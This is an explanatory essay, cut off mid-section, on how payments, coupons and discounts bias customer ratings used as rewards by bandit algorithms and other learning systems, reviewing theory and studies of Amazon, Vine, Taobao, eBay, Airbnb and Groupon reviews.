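# How payments and discounts bias the ratings that learning systems use as rewards

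## Ratings as rewards and the payments attached to them

Online shops, booking sites and app stores ask customers for ratings, and many feed the ratings to software that decides what the next customer sees. Developers of language models similarly have people score or compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers people liked. In both cases the rating serves as a reward, the number that a learning system is trained to maximize. Companies also offer people coupons, discounts, free products or cash to rate something, or to try it so that they can rate it. These payments can change what people report or which people report, and either effect can shift the average rating without any change in the product.

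### A shop that learns from stars

A shop sells several models of headphones and wants to find out which one its customers like best. Each customer buys and rates one model, so the shop never learns what that customer would have thought of the others. This is a *bandit problem*: in each round somebody chooses one option and sees the reward of that option only. The name comes from slot machines. *Risky Business* (Concialdi, 2015) describes the usual example, a gambler in front of several machines who has to decide which to play and for how long. The options are therefore called *arms*, and here each headphone model is an arm. *Regret* is the total true reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. If the average buyer would give the best model 4.5 stars and another model 4.2, each sale of the other model adds 0.3 to the regret, whatever rating that customer gives.

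In the textbook bandit problem, one gambler both picks the arm and pulls it, but a shop involves two parties. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*, use Amazon as their example. Amazon is the *principal*, the platform that wants all options tried often enough to find the best one. The customer is the *player*, who chooses an arm and reports a reward. A customer buying headphones wants one good pair and has no interest in trying other models for the benefit of other customers, so she picks the model with the highest recorded average rating, the *greedy choice*.

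Greedy customers, who always buy the model with the higher average rating, can get stuck on the worse one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) retells the classic example, in which there are two arms, each reward is either 0 or 1, and each arm starts with a single rating. Suppose the arms are two models of a product, and the better one pleases 80% of its buyers and the worse one 60%. With probability 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, the first buyer of the better model is disappointed and the first buyer of the worse model is happy. From then on everybody buys the worse model, because its average includes a 1 and can never fall to zero, while the better model's average stays at zero because nobody buys it again. Each of these sales yields 0.2 less expected satisfaction than a sale of the better model would.

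More reviews at the start help less than one would hope. The chance that *every* early buyer of the better model is disappointed shrinks exponentially with the number of reviews, but less extreme bad luck can also put customers off. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that greedy customers abandon the better model with substantial probability even when they start with many ratings. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of customers, whereas with good bandit algorithms it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from a thousand customers to a million multiplies regret by a thousand in the first case and by two in the second.

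Pessimistic customers do no better in this model. A small share of optimists, who give a little-tried product the benefit of the doubt, helps a great deal. Earlier work found that greedy choice also performs well when customers differ enough from one another in observable ways, though only under strong assumptions about how those differences relate to rewards. Repeat business helps less. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins let each customer make several choices in a row, which gives her her own reason to experiment, but regret still grew linearly for any fixed number of choices.

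### Why platforms pay

An early buyer risks getting a bad product, and later buyers benefit from that buyer's experience. Che and Hörner (2015), in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, add that review systems can make this worse, since a customer who expects others to report can wait. A good new product may then fail because no one is willing to buy it first, which is the "cold start" problem.

Paying players to choose an arm other than the greedy choice is *incentivized exploration*. Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, worked out what it costs. In their model the principal cares less about later rounds, by a factor γ per round. Write OPT for the total reward it could collect if it chose every arm itself. With payments of at most b × OPT, the principal can guarantee a reward of ρ × OPT whenever

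√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ.

A budget of a quarter of OPT is therefore enough to achieve three quarters of OPT for any γ below 1. Concialdi reports more favorable figures, with 20% of profit spent for 80% customer satisfaction. If 20% is the budget b and 80% is the share of OPT achieved, ρ, these figures fit the formula only when γ is below 0.8, which means the platform is fairly impatient. The practical advice in her account is to choose at random, for each customer, between no discount and one large enough to change what the customer buys.

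*Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation* (Wang and Huang, 2018) gives all rounds equal weight and calculates the smallest payment that will persuade a customer to try the arm the shop wants tried. This payment, called the *compensation*, is the highest recorded average minus the recorded average of that arm. For convenience, the model treats a unit of rating and a unit of money as interchangeable. Compensation and regret can differ. Suppose two arms have true means of 0.9 and 0.1, but by chance their recorded averages after twenty observations are reversed. A customer who now picks the worse arm adds 0.8 to regret and receives no compensation, while getting her to pick the better arm takes 0.8 in compensation and adds no regret. Without any payment, regret grows linearly with the number of customers. With payments guided by standard exploration rules, both regret and total compensation grow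 only logarithmically.

Platforms also pay customers for ratings because many never leave one. Writing a review takes effort and mostly helps strangers, so the payment compensates reviewers for some of that effort. It is not meant to steer customers between products.

Early work on incentivized exploration assumed that a paid player still reports an unbiased reward. In Wang and Huang's model, each reward is an independent draw from the arm's own distribution, so a coupon cannot affect it. Liu and colleagues objected that customers tend to give higher ratings after a discount or coupon. They warned that payments may raise a worse arm's average until it looks like the best one, and that customers may keep choosing it after the payments stop. Liu and colleagues' model, like the one in the later *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025), adds a term for the effect of the payment on the reported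 reward.

Che and Hörner raised this worry earlier. They suggested that platforms seldom pay for experimentation perhaps because they can hardly verify that a reviewer tried the product conscientiously and wrote an unbiased review. In their proposal, which uses no money, the site sometimes recommends an unproven product without telling customers which recommendations these are. It does so rarely enough that customers still benefit from following its recommendations.

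### Four payments that look alike

"Incentive" covers several deals that have little in common apart from the money, and the evidence on one need not carry over to another.

A discount on the product pays the customer for choosing it, and most of the bandit literature uses this kind of payment. The customer does not have to leave a rating, and the discount does not depend on the rating she gives. But because she paid less, she may honestly give a higher rating if she is judging value for money.

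Some rewards are given for any rating, good or bad. Che and Hörner mention LaFourchette.com, a restaurant booking site that gave discounts to verified diners who reserved through the site and wrote a review, whatever it said. Even this kind of offer may bias ratings. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2019) cite earlier work on sellers who offer discounts for reviews of any kind, and note that the offer may create an unspoken obligation to return the favour with a good review.

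Reviewers who get a free product from the seller receive it before they write the review. *The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021) explains that in Amazon Vine, sellers send items to an invited group of reviewers, and Amazon expects honest opinions from them. Some of these reviewers would never have bought the item, so they may differ from ordinary buyers even before they try it.

A seller who rewards customers only for praise is buying their ratings. Oak and Shafiq infiltrated an underground market for such deals by posing as buyers in Facebook groups, where agents gave them lists of about 1,600 products. The customer buys the product on Amazon at full price, posts a five-star review and sends a screenshot once it is live. The seller then refunds the customer in full outside Amazon, for example through PayPal. Because these reviewers are real customers who also make genuine purchases,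 their ratings look much like *organic* ratings, which people give without payment, in Amazon's data.

The US Federal Trade Commission's standard warning letter, *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), gives "discounts only for 5-star reviews" as an example of a breach of its Consumer Review Rule. The breach lies in the condition attached to the payment, so the discount breaks the rule even if the reviewer liked the product, as the law firm KJK notes in *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026).

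Payment by result can also fail to encourage exploration, for a reason unrelated to honesty. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015) constructed a case with two familiar arms that yield either a prize or nothing, at slightly different odds, and an untested arm whose odds, as far as the customer can tell, lie between the two. The principal may pay one sum after a prize and another after nothing. The customer prefers the familiar arm with the better odds if winning, payment included, is worth more than losing, and the familiar arm with the worse odds if losing is worth more. Since no pair of payments makes the untested arm the customer's clear favourite, the principal has to pay for choosing that arm, whatever the result.

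### Drift and selection

To separate the two ways in which a payment can distort an average, give every user two possible ratings. R(1) is the rating she would give with payment and R(0) the rating she would give without it. Let S(1) = 1 if she would leave a rating when paid, and S(0) = 1 if she would leave one unpaid. The platform would like to know E[R(0)], the mean unpaid rating over all users, including those who stay silent. From paid users it records E[R(1) | S(1)=1]. Adding and subtracting E[R(0) | S(1)=1] splits the error in two:

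E[R(1) | S(1)=1] − E[R(0)] = E[R(1) − R(0) | S(1)=1] + (E[R(0) | S(1)=1] − E[R(0)])

The first term on the right is the *drift*, the average change that the payment causes in the ratings of the people who rate. The second is the *selection effect*, the gap between the average experience of those who rate and that of all users. The split follows from algebra, so it holds regardless of why people react as they do. An organic average has no drift, but it has its own selection effect, E[R(0) | S(0)=1] − E[R(0)].

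Suppose 100 people have bought a pair of headphones. Half would give it 5 stars and half would give it 3, so the true mean is 4.0. Without payment, 30 of the happy buyers and 10 of the disappointed ones leave a rating. With payment, 40 of the happy buyers and 30 of the disappointed ones do, and the disappointed raters each add half a star to their rating.

| | Happy raters | Disappointed raters | Recorded average | Drift | Selection effect |
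|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates, unpaid | 50 | 50 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Unpaid | 30 | 10 | 4.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Paid | 40 | 30 | 4.36 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

Whenever the payment changed a buyer's rating, it raised it, yet the average fell and came closer to the truth. The payment raised the average by 0.21 through drift and lowered it by 0.36 by reducing the selection effect. A shop that compared the two averages would see a drop of 0.14 and might conclude that payment makes buyers harsher, although no buyer in the example became harsher.

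Small changes to the numbers reverse the result. If the disappointed raters added more than about 0.83 of a star instead of half, the paid average would exceed the unpaid one. If the payment left every opinion unchanged but brought in only happy buyers, so that 50 of them rated alongside the same 10 disappointed ones, the average would rise to 4.67 without any drift. We therefore can't infer either term just from whether the average rises or falls.

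The table's unpaid row, in which disappointed buyers stay silent, is invented but plausible. Garg and Johari cite figures showing that almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that more than 90% of the eBay sellers in one study had at least 98% positive feedback. They also cite an Airbnb study in which inducing more reviews brought in more negative ones, which suggests that guests with bad experiences are less likely to write unprompted.

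Selection explains only part of the inflation. In an experiment that Garg and Johari analysed on an online labour market, 80.6% of freelancers received the top star rating, while fewer than 35.8% received the highest phrase on scales with labels such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired". Many clients seem to give five stars for any acceptable job. Such a habit raises R(0) itself, so it does not appear in either drift or the selection effect. The decomposition measures how far ratings are from those all users would give without payment, and those unpaid ratings may still be an inaccurate measure of quality.

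A shop uses its averages mostly to rank products, and an error common to all arms would not change the ranking. But payments for exploration go to only some arms. If the shop in the example also sells a second model of headphones that has exactly the same 100 opinions, and pays nobody to rate it, the shop records 4.50 for the second model and 4.36 for the first. The payment makes the first model's average more accurate, but it also makes that model look worse than an identical product.

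## How payment changes the rating a person gives

Nobody can observe drift directly, because we never see how a paid buyer would have rated the product unpaid. Researchers either compare paid and unpaid ratings that are alike in other respects, or pay some people but not others and compare their ratings. Amazon's older reviews suit the first method because, until October 2016, Amazon let sellers give away products in exchange for reviews if the reviewer disclosed the deal.

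### Free products from Amazon sellers

Park, Shin and Xie (2023), in *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews*, collected all 654,463 reviews of 5,273 Amazon products in September 2016. They found a disclaimer such as "received this product for free" or "received this at a discount" in 241,831 of them. They compared these paid reviews with 310,580 reviews that had no disclaimer and were tagged by Amazon as verified purchases. Each product had at least one disclosed paid review by one of Amazon's top 1,000 reviewers, so the products are not a random sample of Amazon's stock.

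The paid reviews averaged 4.73 stars and the verified ones 4.08. Only 0.5% of the paid reviews gave one star, compared with 11.1% of the verified reviews. But sellers who give products away may sell better products, so Park and colleagues also compared the two kinds of review for the same product. They adjusted for the reviewer's rank on Amazon, how many reviews the reviewer had written and when in the product's life the review appeared. Paid reviews were still 0.48 stars higher.

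That figure still compares different people. Active paid reviewers told Park and colleagues in interviews that sellers approach people whose earlier paid reviews were positive and informative. If sellers pick generous reviewers, paid ratings will be higher even if payment changes nobody's opinion. The main data can't separate this selection from the effect of payment, because 98% of the reviewers in it wrote only one review. Park and colleagues therefore studied 620 of Amazon's top 1,000 reviewers who had written both paid and unpaid reviews. On average, the same reviewer gave 0.17 stars more when she disclosed that the product was free or discounted.

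The 0.17 is a cleaner estimate of drift than the 0.48 because a reviewer's general generosity affects both sides of its comparison and cancels out. The 0.31 difference between the two figures does not isolate the effect of choosing generous reviewers, because the 0.17 comes from people who review products almost as a job, while most of the people behind the 0.48 appear in the data only once. People getting their first free product may react more or less strongly than people who are used to getting them.

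Even when the same person writes both, paid and unpaid reviews differ in other ways. People seldom buy a product they have also received for free, so a reviewer's paid and unpaid ratings mostly concern different products. If she accepts only products she expects to like, that will raise her paid ratings. She also has to review what a seller sends her, but she can choose which of her own purchases to review and may do so mainly when something has gone wrong. A free product is also easier to like than one she bought, which is an effect of price.

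Other errors make 0.17 too low. Some of the verified reviews may come from reviewers who didn't disclose a reward. A top reviewer who hopes for more offers also has a reason to be generous in any review that sellers might read, even when she bought the product herself. So 0.17 stars is a reasonable working figure for heavy reviewers who deal with sellers, though it could be too high or too low. It doesn't measure how a coupon affects an ordinary customer's rating.

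Payment also seems to help bad products more than good ones. Park and colleagues used quality scores for 105 appliances and electronic products from Consumer Reports, an American organization that tests products. They estimated that paid reviews were about 0.49 stars higher than verified reviews for the worst products in a category, and 0.12 stars higher for the best. The five-star limit may explain part of this, because a product that already gets mostly fives has little room to rise.

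This pattern harms a shop's product rankings more than uniform inflation would. The estimated inflation is 0.45 stars for a product at the 10th percentile of quality in its category and 0.16 stars for one at the 90th, so paid reviews would make the two look 0.29 stars closer together than verified reviews do. A shop that pays for reviews of both would need more ratings to tell which is better, and could get the order wrong if the true difference is small.

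### What happened when Amazon banned them

Amazon banned new reviews of this kind on 3 October 2016 and started to delete the old ones, but 35% of the paid reviews in the data were still online in March 2017. Park and colleagues could therefore compare products that had lost some or all of their paid reviews with products that had lost none. They measured how each group changed after the ban and took the difference between the two changes, so that any trend common to all products would cancel out. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the ban.

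Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Park and colleagues used its sales ranking, in which a higher number means fewer sales. After the ban, the ranking number rose 9.1% more for products that lost paid reviews. The increase was larger for products whose average rating fell further when Amazon deleted the reviews, which suggests that the inflated ratings had attracted buyers. These buyers could have read the disclaimers, but evidently many still trusted the ratings too much.

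Some of these buyers regretted the purchase. The number of one-star verified reviews fell by about 4% once paid reviews disappeared, and it still fell after Park and colleagues adjusted for lower sales. As a check, they compared Amazon's US site with its UK site, which introduced the same ban seven weeks later. During those weeks, products sold on both sites lost sales and received fewer one-star reviews in the US. Both drops were larger than in the main comparison.

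If paid praise attracts buyers who then complain, it lowers verified ratings, and this accounts for part of the 0.48 gap. That part is probably tiny, because replacing 4% of the one-star reviews with five-star ones would raise the verified average by only about 0.02 stars. A different team, Park, Aziz and Lee (2022), point out in *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?* that paid reviews are often a small share of all reviews on a platform, which makes any influence on the others worth studying. The share was 37% in the sample of 5,273 products, which were chosen because they had paid reviews.

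### Pleasing the seller

Reviewers who want more free products have a reason to please the sellers who provide them. Amazon's Vine programme removes most of that reason. Amazon invites the reviewers, who pick one or two items a month from a list and remain anonymous to the sellers, so a seller offended by a harsh review can't withhold future products from the person who wrote it.

Park and colleagues found no inflation in Vine ratings. Across 432 products with both kinds of review, Vine ratings were 0.035 stars lower than verified ones, which is well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.10 to +0.03, rules out a gap anywhere near 0.48. Vine ratings of low-quality products were no more inflated than those of good ones.

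Vine reviewers also get products for free, so a free product does not by itself raise ratings by half a star. That favors self-interest as an explanation over gratitude for the gift or pleasure in it. But the comparison doesn't isolate self-interest, because Vine also takes the choice of reviewers away from sellers. If sellers had been picking generous reviewers, letting Amazon choose instead would lower the average rating even if no reviewer cared about getting more free products. The choice of reviewers can't explain the 0.17 gap between ratings by the same person, but that gap comes from different reviewers and products.

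Vine reviewers rate like verified buyers with similar records, but adding their ratings may still change a product's plain average, which matters if a learning system uses those ratings as rewards. The estimate of no gap adjusts for how active each reviewer is, and active reviewers tend to give higher ratings. In the same regression, a reviewer who has written ten times as many reviews gives about 0.38 stars more, with rank and the other factors held fixed.

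Payment from a platform can also affect ratings. Khern-am-nuai, Kannan and Ghasemkhani (2018), in *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform*, studied a review site that suddenly began to pay for reviews, with Amazon as the comparison. Reviews on the paying site became significantly more positive. The site gained new reviewers, but its existing reviewers contributed less. A disproportionate share of the additional reviews went to products with high ratings, so the site's average could have risen partly because people reviewed better products. The Vine comparison avoids that problem because it uses paid and unpaid ratings of the same product.

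From March 2012, sellers on Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, could fund small rewards for feedback, such as half a yuan, but could not choose who received them. Taobao's algorithm gave the rewards to buyers who wrote informative comments, whether favorable or critical. *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) examined almost seven million transactions by 12,857 sellers and compared the same seller's product at times with and without the reward. Buyers wrote longer comments when there was a reward, but their feedback did not become more positive.

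Taobao's result suggests that ratings can stay unbiased even when the seller provides the money, if the platform decides who has earned it. Two things weaken this evidence a little. Taobao automatically enters a positive rating when a buyer leaves no rating, so an upward shift would be hard to see. Also, Lingfang Li had herself suggested the reward scheme to Alibaba, Taobao's owner, which supplied the data.

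### Returning a favour

A customer may also rate a seller generously to return a kindness, without expecting future rewards. Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, tested this reciprocity by selling on eBay. They opened two accounts, built up similar records of positive feedback and auctioned identical USB drives for an average of $3.82. In some listings, they promised $1 or $2 back in return for "honest feedback", so a buyer could complain and still collect the money.

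Cabral and Li also varied the service. They posted some drives as soon as the buyer had paid and held back others for two weeks. Every buyer who got fast shipping and left feedback left positive feedback, with or without a rebate. Because eBay had no better rating to give, those sales could not show any upward drift. The slow sales could:

| Rebate | Slow sales | No feedback | Positive | Neutral or negative |
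|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| $1 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| $2 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

When shipping was slow, 42% of the feedback buyers left without a rebate was neutral or negative, compared with 25% with a $1 rebate and 9% with a $2 rebate. Cabral and Li concluded that sellers can buy feedback, but that the feedback they buy is biased.

The paper describes the rebate as a way of silencing disgruntled buyers, which would make it a selection effect. But the share of buyers who left no feedback fell from 40% to about a quarter with a rebate. If the rebate had only silenced complainers, that share would have risen. The table would look the same under either of two explanations. Some disappointed buyers may have given a better rating than they otherwise would have, which is drift. Or complainers may have gone quiet while contented buyers who would not otherwise have left feedback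 did so to collect the dollar.

It also contains very few people. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.15 when comparing 5 complaints out of 12 with 1 out of 11, meaning a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven if the rebate did nothing. The $2 rebate for slow sales was also offered from a different account and in later months than the $1 rebate.

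Cabral and Li pooled all 201 sales in a regression to gain statistical power. They scored positive feedback as 1, silence as 0 and neutral or negative feedback as −1. The $2 rebate raised this score by a statistically significant 0.31, and the $1 rebate raised it by a non-significant 0.09. However, the score combines changes in the ratings buyers give with changes in whether they rate at all, since it also rises when a satisfied buyer leaves feedback instead of staying silent. In the 2015 journal version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, the main conclusion is still that a rebate significantly reduced the likelihood of negative feedback after slow shipping.

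For about the first two months of the experiment, a research assistant mistakenly sent the promised dollar as soon as the buyer paid for the drive, so these buyers could no longer earn anything by leaving feedback. In the next round, the dollar came after the feedback. In both rounds, 48 of 60 buyers left positive feedback and 12 left none. Cabral and Li took this as a sign that buyers were returning a favour rather than working for a reward. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because both rounds included buyers who were offered no rebate. About three quarters of unpaid buyers left feedback, so the dollar may have made little difference whenever it arrived.

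Reciprocity fits the Vine result if reviewers feel indebted to Amazon, because Amazon gains nothing from praise for one particular product. The Taobao result is harder to explain this way, since the seller paid the money there. But half a yuan is a token payment, while $2 was more than half the price of an eBay drive. A customer can easily feel indebted for the $2 but not for the half yuan.

### A better mood while writing

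Kaitlin Woolley, a marketing researcher at Cornell, began studying paid reviews after a conference talk on how incentives reduce bias. The speaker's idea was that payment brings in customers who would otherwise stay silent (the selection effect). Woolley told El-Shamandi Ahmed and Jeon (2022), in *Why It's Wise to Pay Customers to Write Reviews*, that it occurred to her that payment might also add bias by changing what people write (drift).

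*Incentives Increase Relative Positivity of Review Content and Enjoyment of Review Writing* (Woolley and Sharif, 2021) proposes that people enjoy receiving a reward and that this pleasure carries over to the writing, making the review more positive. In controlled experiments, participants reviewed things such as videos and service providers. Those who expected a reward enjoyed writing their reviews more and used more positive language relative to negative language. Text-analysis software and human judges both detected this difference in language, and non-monetary rewards produced it too.

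Fleischman (2021), in *Incentivized product reviews*, describes seven experiments. In the last two, the researchers asked Cornell students to review campus dining or their spring semester. They told half the students in advance that they would be paid, and paid the others afterwards. Expecting payment made the dining-hall reviews 55% more positive, according to Woolley.

This design comes closer to isolating drift than the Amazon comparison does. Both groups wrote about the same kind of experience and both received something, so the main difference was what the students knew as they wrote. Self-selection, which complicates comparisons of real customer reviews, has little effect here because the researchers asked everybody to write.

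But the 55% refers to the emotional tone of the text and can't be converted into stars. A student could describe her lunch more cheerfully and still give it four out of five. This result matters more to a shop that trains a model on the wording of reviews than to one that averages stars.

In one further experiment, the effect shrank when participants understood the money as a reward for "participating in an experiment" instead of for "writing a review". In another, people reviewed a popular breakfast cereal, some after reading negative information about the company. Compensation did not make reviews more positive when the writer had a poor view of the company.

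Both results fit the mood explanation, which requires that people connect the reward with the writing and feel good about it. They also fit reciprocity, since a participant hardly owes anybody praise for money she received for taking part in a study, and few people want to do a favour for a company they dislike. The participants' reports that they enjoyed the writing more are better evidence for mood, because returning a favour could just as well feel like a chore.

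Vine reviewers don't give more stars than verified buyers, so pleasure in a free product doesn't always raise star ratings. Vine reviewers may have grown used to free products, or the pleasure may affect their wording but not their stars. The Vine comparison covered only stars, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

### Resenting the offer

Some customers see an offer of money as an attempt to buy their opinion, and a few respond by being more critical. In one online experiment, 183 recent Amazon customers imagined finding a card in their parcel with a request for a review. For about half of them, the card also included an offer of a $10 gift card. The offer raised the stated likelihood of writing a review by about 37 percentage points but hardly changed the number of stars they expected to give.

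Participants' answers about how they felt suggest why the overall change in stars was close to zero. A wish to return the favour accounted for a rise of about 0.04 stars, and a sense of being bought accounted for a fall of about 0.06. When 168 German students imagined reviewing a fitness DVD, the rise was 0.09 stars and the fall was 0.16, and the overall change was again close to zero. The sense of being bought rose more among students told they were only moderately satisfied with the DVD than among those told they were very satisfied.

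These reviews were imagined, and the evidence for two opposing feelings comes from a questionnaire, since the researchers varied only the offer and the satisfaction. Still, the experiments show how the average drift can be zero even when some customers respond to the payment. The pattern is also the opposite of the one in Amazon's seller-supplied reviews, where the gap was largest for the worst products.

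One likely reason is that people who dislike a seller's offer can turn it down, so they never become paid reviewers or appear in the Amazon comparison. A shop that sends a coupon to every buyer reaches these people too, and some may take the coupon and rate the product lower to prove that it hasn't swayed them. Applying Park and colleagues' figure of 0.17 to such a scheme would therefore be risky.

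Customers have more reason to resent an offer that requires praise. *Cashback for Positive Reviews* (2026) reports a survey of 460 Chinese online shoppers who had all encountered such offers, typically on a card packed with the product. The more disappointment, anger and regret the shoppers reported, the more strongly they felt that the merchant had broken an unspoken promise to deal honestly. Those who felt this most strongly were the least willing to leave a positive review and rated the store lower. The link was stronger when they felt a loss of long-term trust than when they felt cheated in a single transaction.

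The survey relied on shoppers' own reports and had no comparison group that had never received such an offer. It therefore shows that angrier shoppers are less willing to praise a store, but not whether the offers lower ratings overall. Sellers still buy five-star reviews from shoppers who accept, as Oak and Shafiq saw in the Facebook groups they infiltrated. Shoppers who find the offer insulting may write nothing or leave an unpaid bad review.

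### Whether larger payments cause more drift

In Cabral and Li's study, complaints after slow shipping were rarer with a rebate, and the working paper's figures show a larger drop at $2 than at $1. The size of the rebate therefore seems to affect the content of feedback, even though the journal abstract reports that the likelihood of feedback hardly increased with the rebate and that neither the speed of feedback nor the bidding changed.

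Even on the likelihood of feedback, the working paper's results are less clear-cut than the abstract. With fast shipping, 76% of buyers left feedback without a rebate, 79% with a $1 rebate and 93% with a $2 rebate. Cabral and Li call the rise at $2 statistically significant when they discuss the raw percentages, but in their regression neither rebate has a significant effect on the feedback rate.

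Woolley and Sharif used rewards of $0.20 and $1.00, so a very small payment may be enough to change how people write. They did not systematically compare the two amounts. Woolley expects a $5 reward to have more effect than a five-cent one, because a more exciting reward should put people in a better mood. But Taobao's half-yuan rewards produced no measurable bias.

The four causes may respond differently to the size of the payment. Gratitude and good mood should grow with the gift, up to a point. The value of the current product may matter little to a reviewer who hopes the seller will send more. Resentment could also grow with the payment, since a large sum looks more like a bribe, and ratings might then rise with small payments and fall with large ones.

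To decide how to spend a review budget, a shop needs to know how the increase in ratings depends on the size of the payment. Suppose it has $20 for reviews of one product, which will have 100 ratings in all, and that a $1 payment raises a rating by 0.1 stars. If the increase is proportional to the payment, a $2 payment raises a rating by 0.2 stars, so twenty $1 payments and ten $2 payments both raise the product's average by 0.02 stars. If a payment of any size adds 0.1 stars, ten $2 payments raise the average by only 0.01 stars, and the shop should pay fewer people more to limit the bias. Cabral and Li's regression estimates, 0.09 for $1 and 0.31 for $2, have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.15, so they are compatible with both patterns.

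## How a lower price changes the rating

A discount can raise a rating without any gratitude, good mood or hope of further gifts, because a customer who paid less got more for her money. Suppose buyers rate a product by its quality minus something for what it cost them:

R = q − w × p

Suppose a customer's rating is q − w × p, where q is the quality in stars, p is the price before any discount, and w is the weight she gives to price, in stars per dollar. A discount of d dollars raises the rating by w × d, to q − w × (p − d). If w is 0.02, a customer who would give a pair of headphones 4.2 stars at $60 gives them 4.5 stars with a $15 coupon. Both ratings are honest, because she is judging whether the headphones are worth the money, and they are a better buy at $45.

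### Whether the extra stars are a bias

*Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) defines the error in a review as the gap between the observed reputation and the true one. When buyers take price into account, the true reputation depends on the price, so the shop first has to decide which price it cares about.

Suppose the coupon will soon end, so the shop wants to know how good the headphones are at full price. The correct rating is 4.2, and the extra 0.3 is drift. A rival model that gets 4.3 stars at full price is the better product, but it now looks worse. If 20 coupon buyers have each given the first model 4.5 stars, it takes 40 ratings at full price to bring its average down to 4.3. Until then, customers who follow the averages keep buying the worse model, and each of those sales adds 0.1 to the regret.

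If the shop plans to charge $45 from now on, 4.5 is the correct figure, and the shop can treat the headphones at $45 and at $60 as two different arms. If the shop instead wants to know q, which excludes price, even its organic ratings are biased against expensive products. With the same w, a $100 model would be rated 0.8 stars lower than an equally good $60 model.

In *Price Effects in Online Product Reviews*, Li and Hitt study markets where prices change often, using digital cameras as their example. They point out that reviews may reflect the difference between quality and price, which makes them a biased signal of quality for later customers who don't know what earlier ones paid. A learning algorithm that stores star ratings without prices receives the same biased signal.

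### The studies cited for the coupon claim

The bandit literature's claim that coupons raise ratings has less support than one might expect. Liu and colleagues attribute it to "industrial level experiments" in three works: Martensen, Gronholdt and Kristensen (2000), Ehsani and Ehsani (2015), and Razak, Nirwanto and Triatmanto (2016). They also cite the first, along with Lee and Lin (2005), for the idea that compensation could even be the main driver of customer satisfaction.

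Liu and colleagues report no figures from these works when they make the claim. They also don't mention any comparison between ratings given with a coupon and similar ratings given without one, which is needed to estimate drift. A correlation between satisfaction and a favourable opinion of the price would not be enough, both because satisfaction is different from a posted rating and because a customer who is pleased with a purchase may be more inclined to call the price fair.

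A shop can't get a value for w from the claim as Liu and colleagues present it. The claim also doesn't establish their model's more specific assumption that drift never falls as compensation rises. Studies of actual prices and ratings are more informative.

### Restaurant menus and Paris apartments

In *The Effect of Price on Firm Reputation*, Luca and Reshef used daily menu prices and ratings from a large restaurant-ordering platform. They found that a 1% price increase lowers the average rating by 3% to 5%. The effect seems to come from the level of the price rather than from customers punishing a restaurant for raising it. This favours the value-for-money formula, in which a diner needs to know only what she paid.

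The estimate applies to small price changes at most, so a shop can't scale it up to the size of a typical coupon. For a four-star restaurant, 3% to 5% is 0.12 to 0.20 stars, which is a lot for a 1% price change that many diners would hardly notice. At the same rate, a 10% discount would raise the restaurant to at least 5.2 stars on a five-star scale.

Airbnb data show an effect in the same direction, but a much smaller one. In *Value for Money and Selection*, Carnehl, Schaefer and colleagues (2022) studied Airbnb listings in Paris during 2017. More expensive apartments had *better* ratings. Over half of the listings in the top third by price showed five stars, compared with under 40% in the bottom third. But expensive apartments may be nicer, and hosts with good ratings can charge more, so Carnehl and colleagues compared each listing with itself over time. They related the average price of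 bookings reviewed in one month to the rating displayed at the start of the next, adjusting for the month, the number of ratings and how often the host replied to inquiries.

Within the same listing, higher prices went with lower ratings. The coefficient on the logarithm of price was −0.026 for the overall rating and −0.035 for the value-for-money rating, both clearly distinguishable from zero, while the coefficient for the location rating was 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. This is roughly what we would expect if guests were judging value, since an apartment's location doesn't change with its price. But ratings of the description's accuracy fell almost as much as overall ratings, so asking separately about one aspect of the stay doesn't necessarily keep price from affecting the answer.

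These coefficients understate the effect on a new guest's rating, because the displayed rating averages all the ratings a listing has ever received, and one month's guests can barely move it. Halving the price would raise the overall displayed rating by only 0.018 stars. But if a single new guest adds the thirtieth rating, that guest's own rating would have to rise by about half a star to raise the average by that much. On the same rough assumption, a 10% discount would add about 0.08 stars to the guest's rating. The true figure depends on how many ratings each listing has.

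Some of the effect may come from hosts' extra effort. Carnehl and colleagues found signs that hosts with relatively low ratings combine lower prices with more effort, such as better communication with guests. They adjusted for reply rates, but reply rates capture only part of that effort, so guests may have been rewarding better service as well as a lower price.

Airbnb hosts seem to know that discounts help their ratings. Airbnb rounded displayed ratings to half stars, and hosts just below the next half star tended to lower their prices, while hosts just above it charged more. New hosts who started with a discount got better value-for-money ratings and more bookings, and could later charge relatively more. A first-period discount of five euros a night, or 7%, was associated with about 68 euros (3%) more revenue a month in the medium run. Guests who pay the later, higher price choose the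 apartment partly because of ratings from guests who paid less. Carnehl and colleagues also cite Sorokin (2021), who found that producers on the video game platform Steam use discounts to reach higher rating tiers.

### Vouchers that went with lower ratings

Discounts don't always raise ratings. Groupon sells vouchers for local businesses, typically at about half the list price. In *The Groupon Effect on Yelp Ratings*, Byers, Mitzenmacher and Zervas (2012) matched 5,472 businesses that had run Groupon offers in 2011 with their pages on the review site Yelp. Reviews that mentioned Groupon averaged 3.27 stars, while other reviews of these businesses averaged 3.73. The value-for-money formula alone would predict higher ratings with such a large discount.

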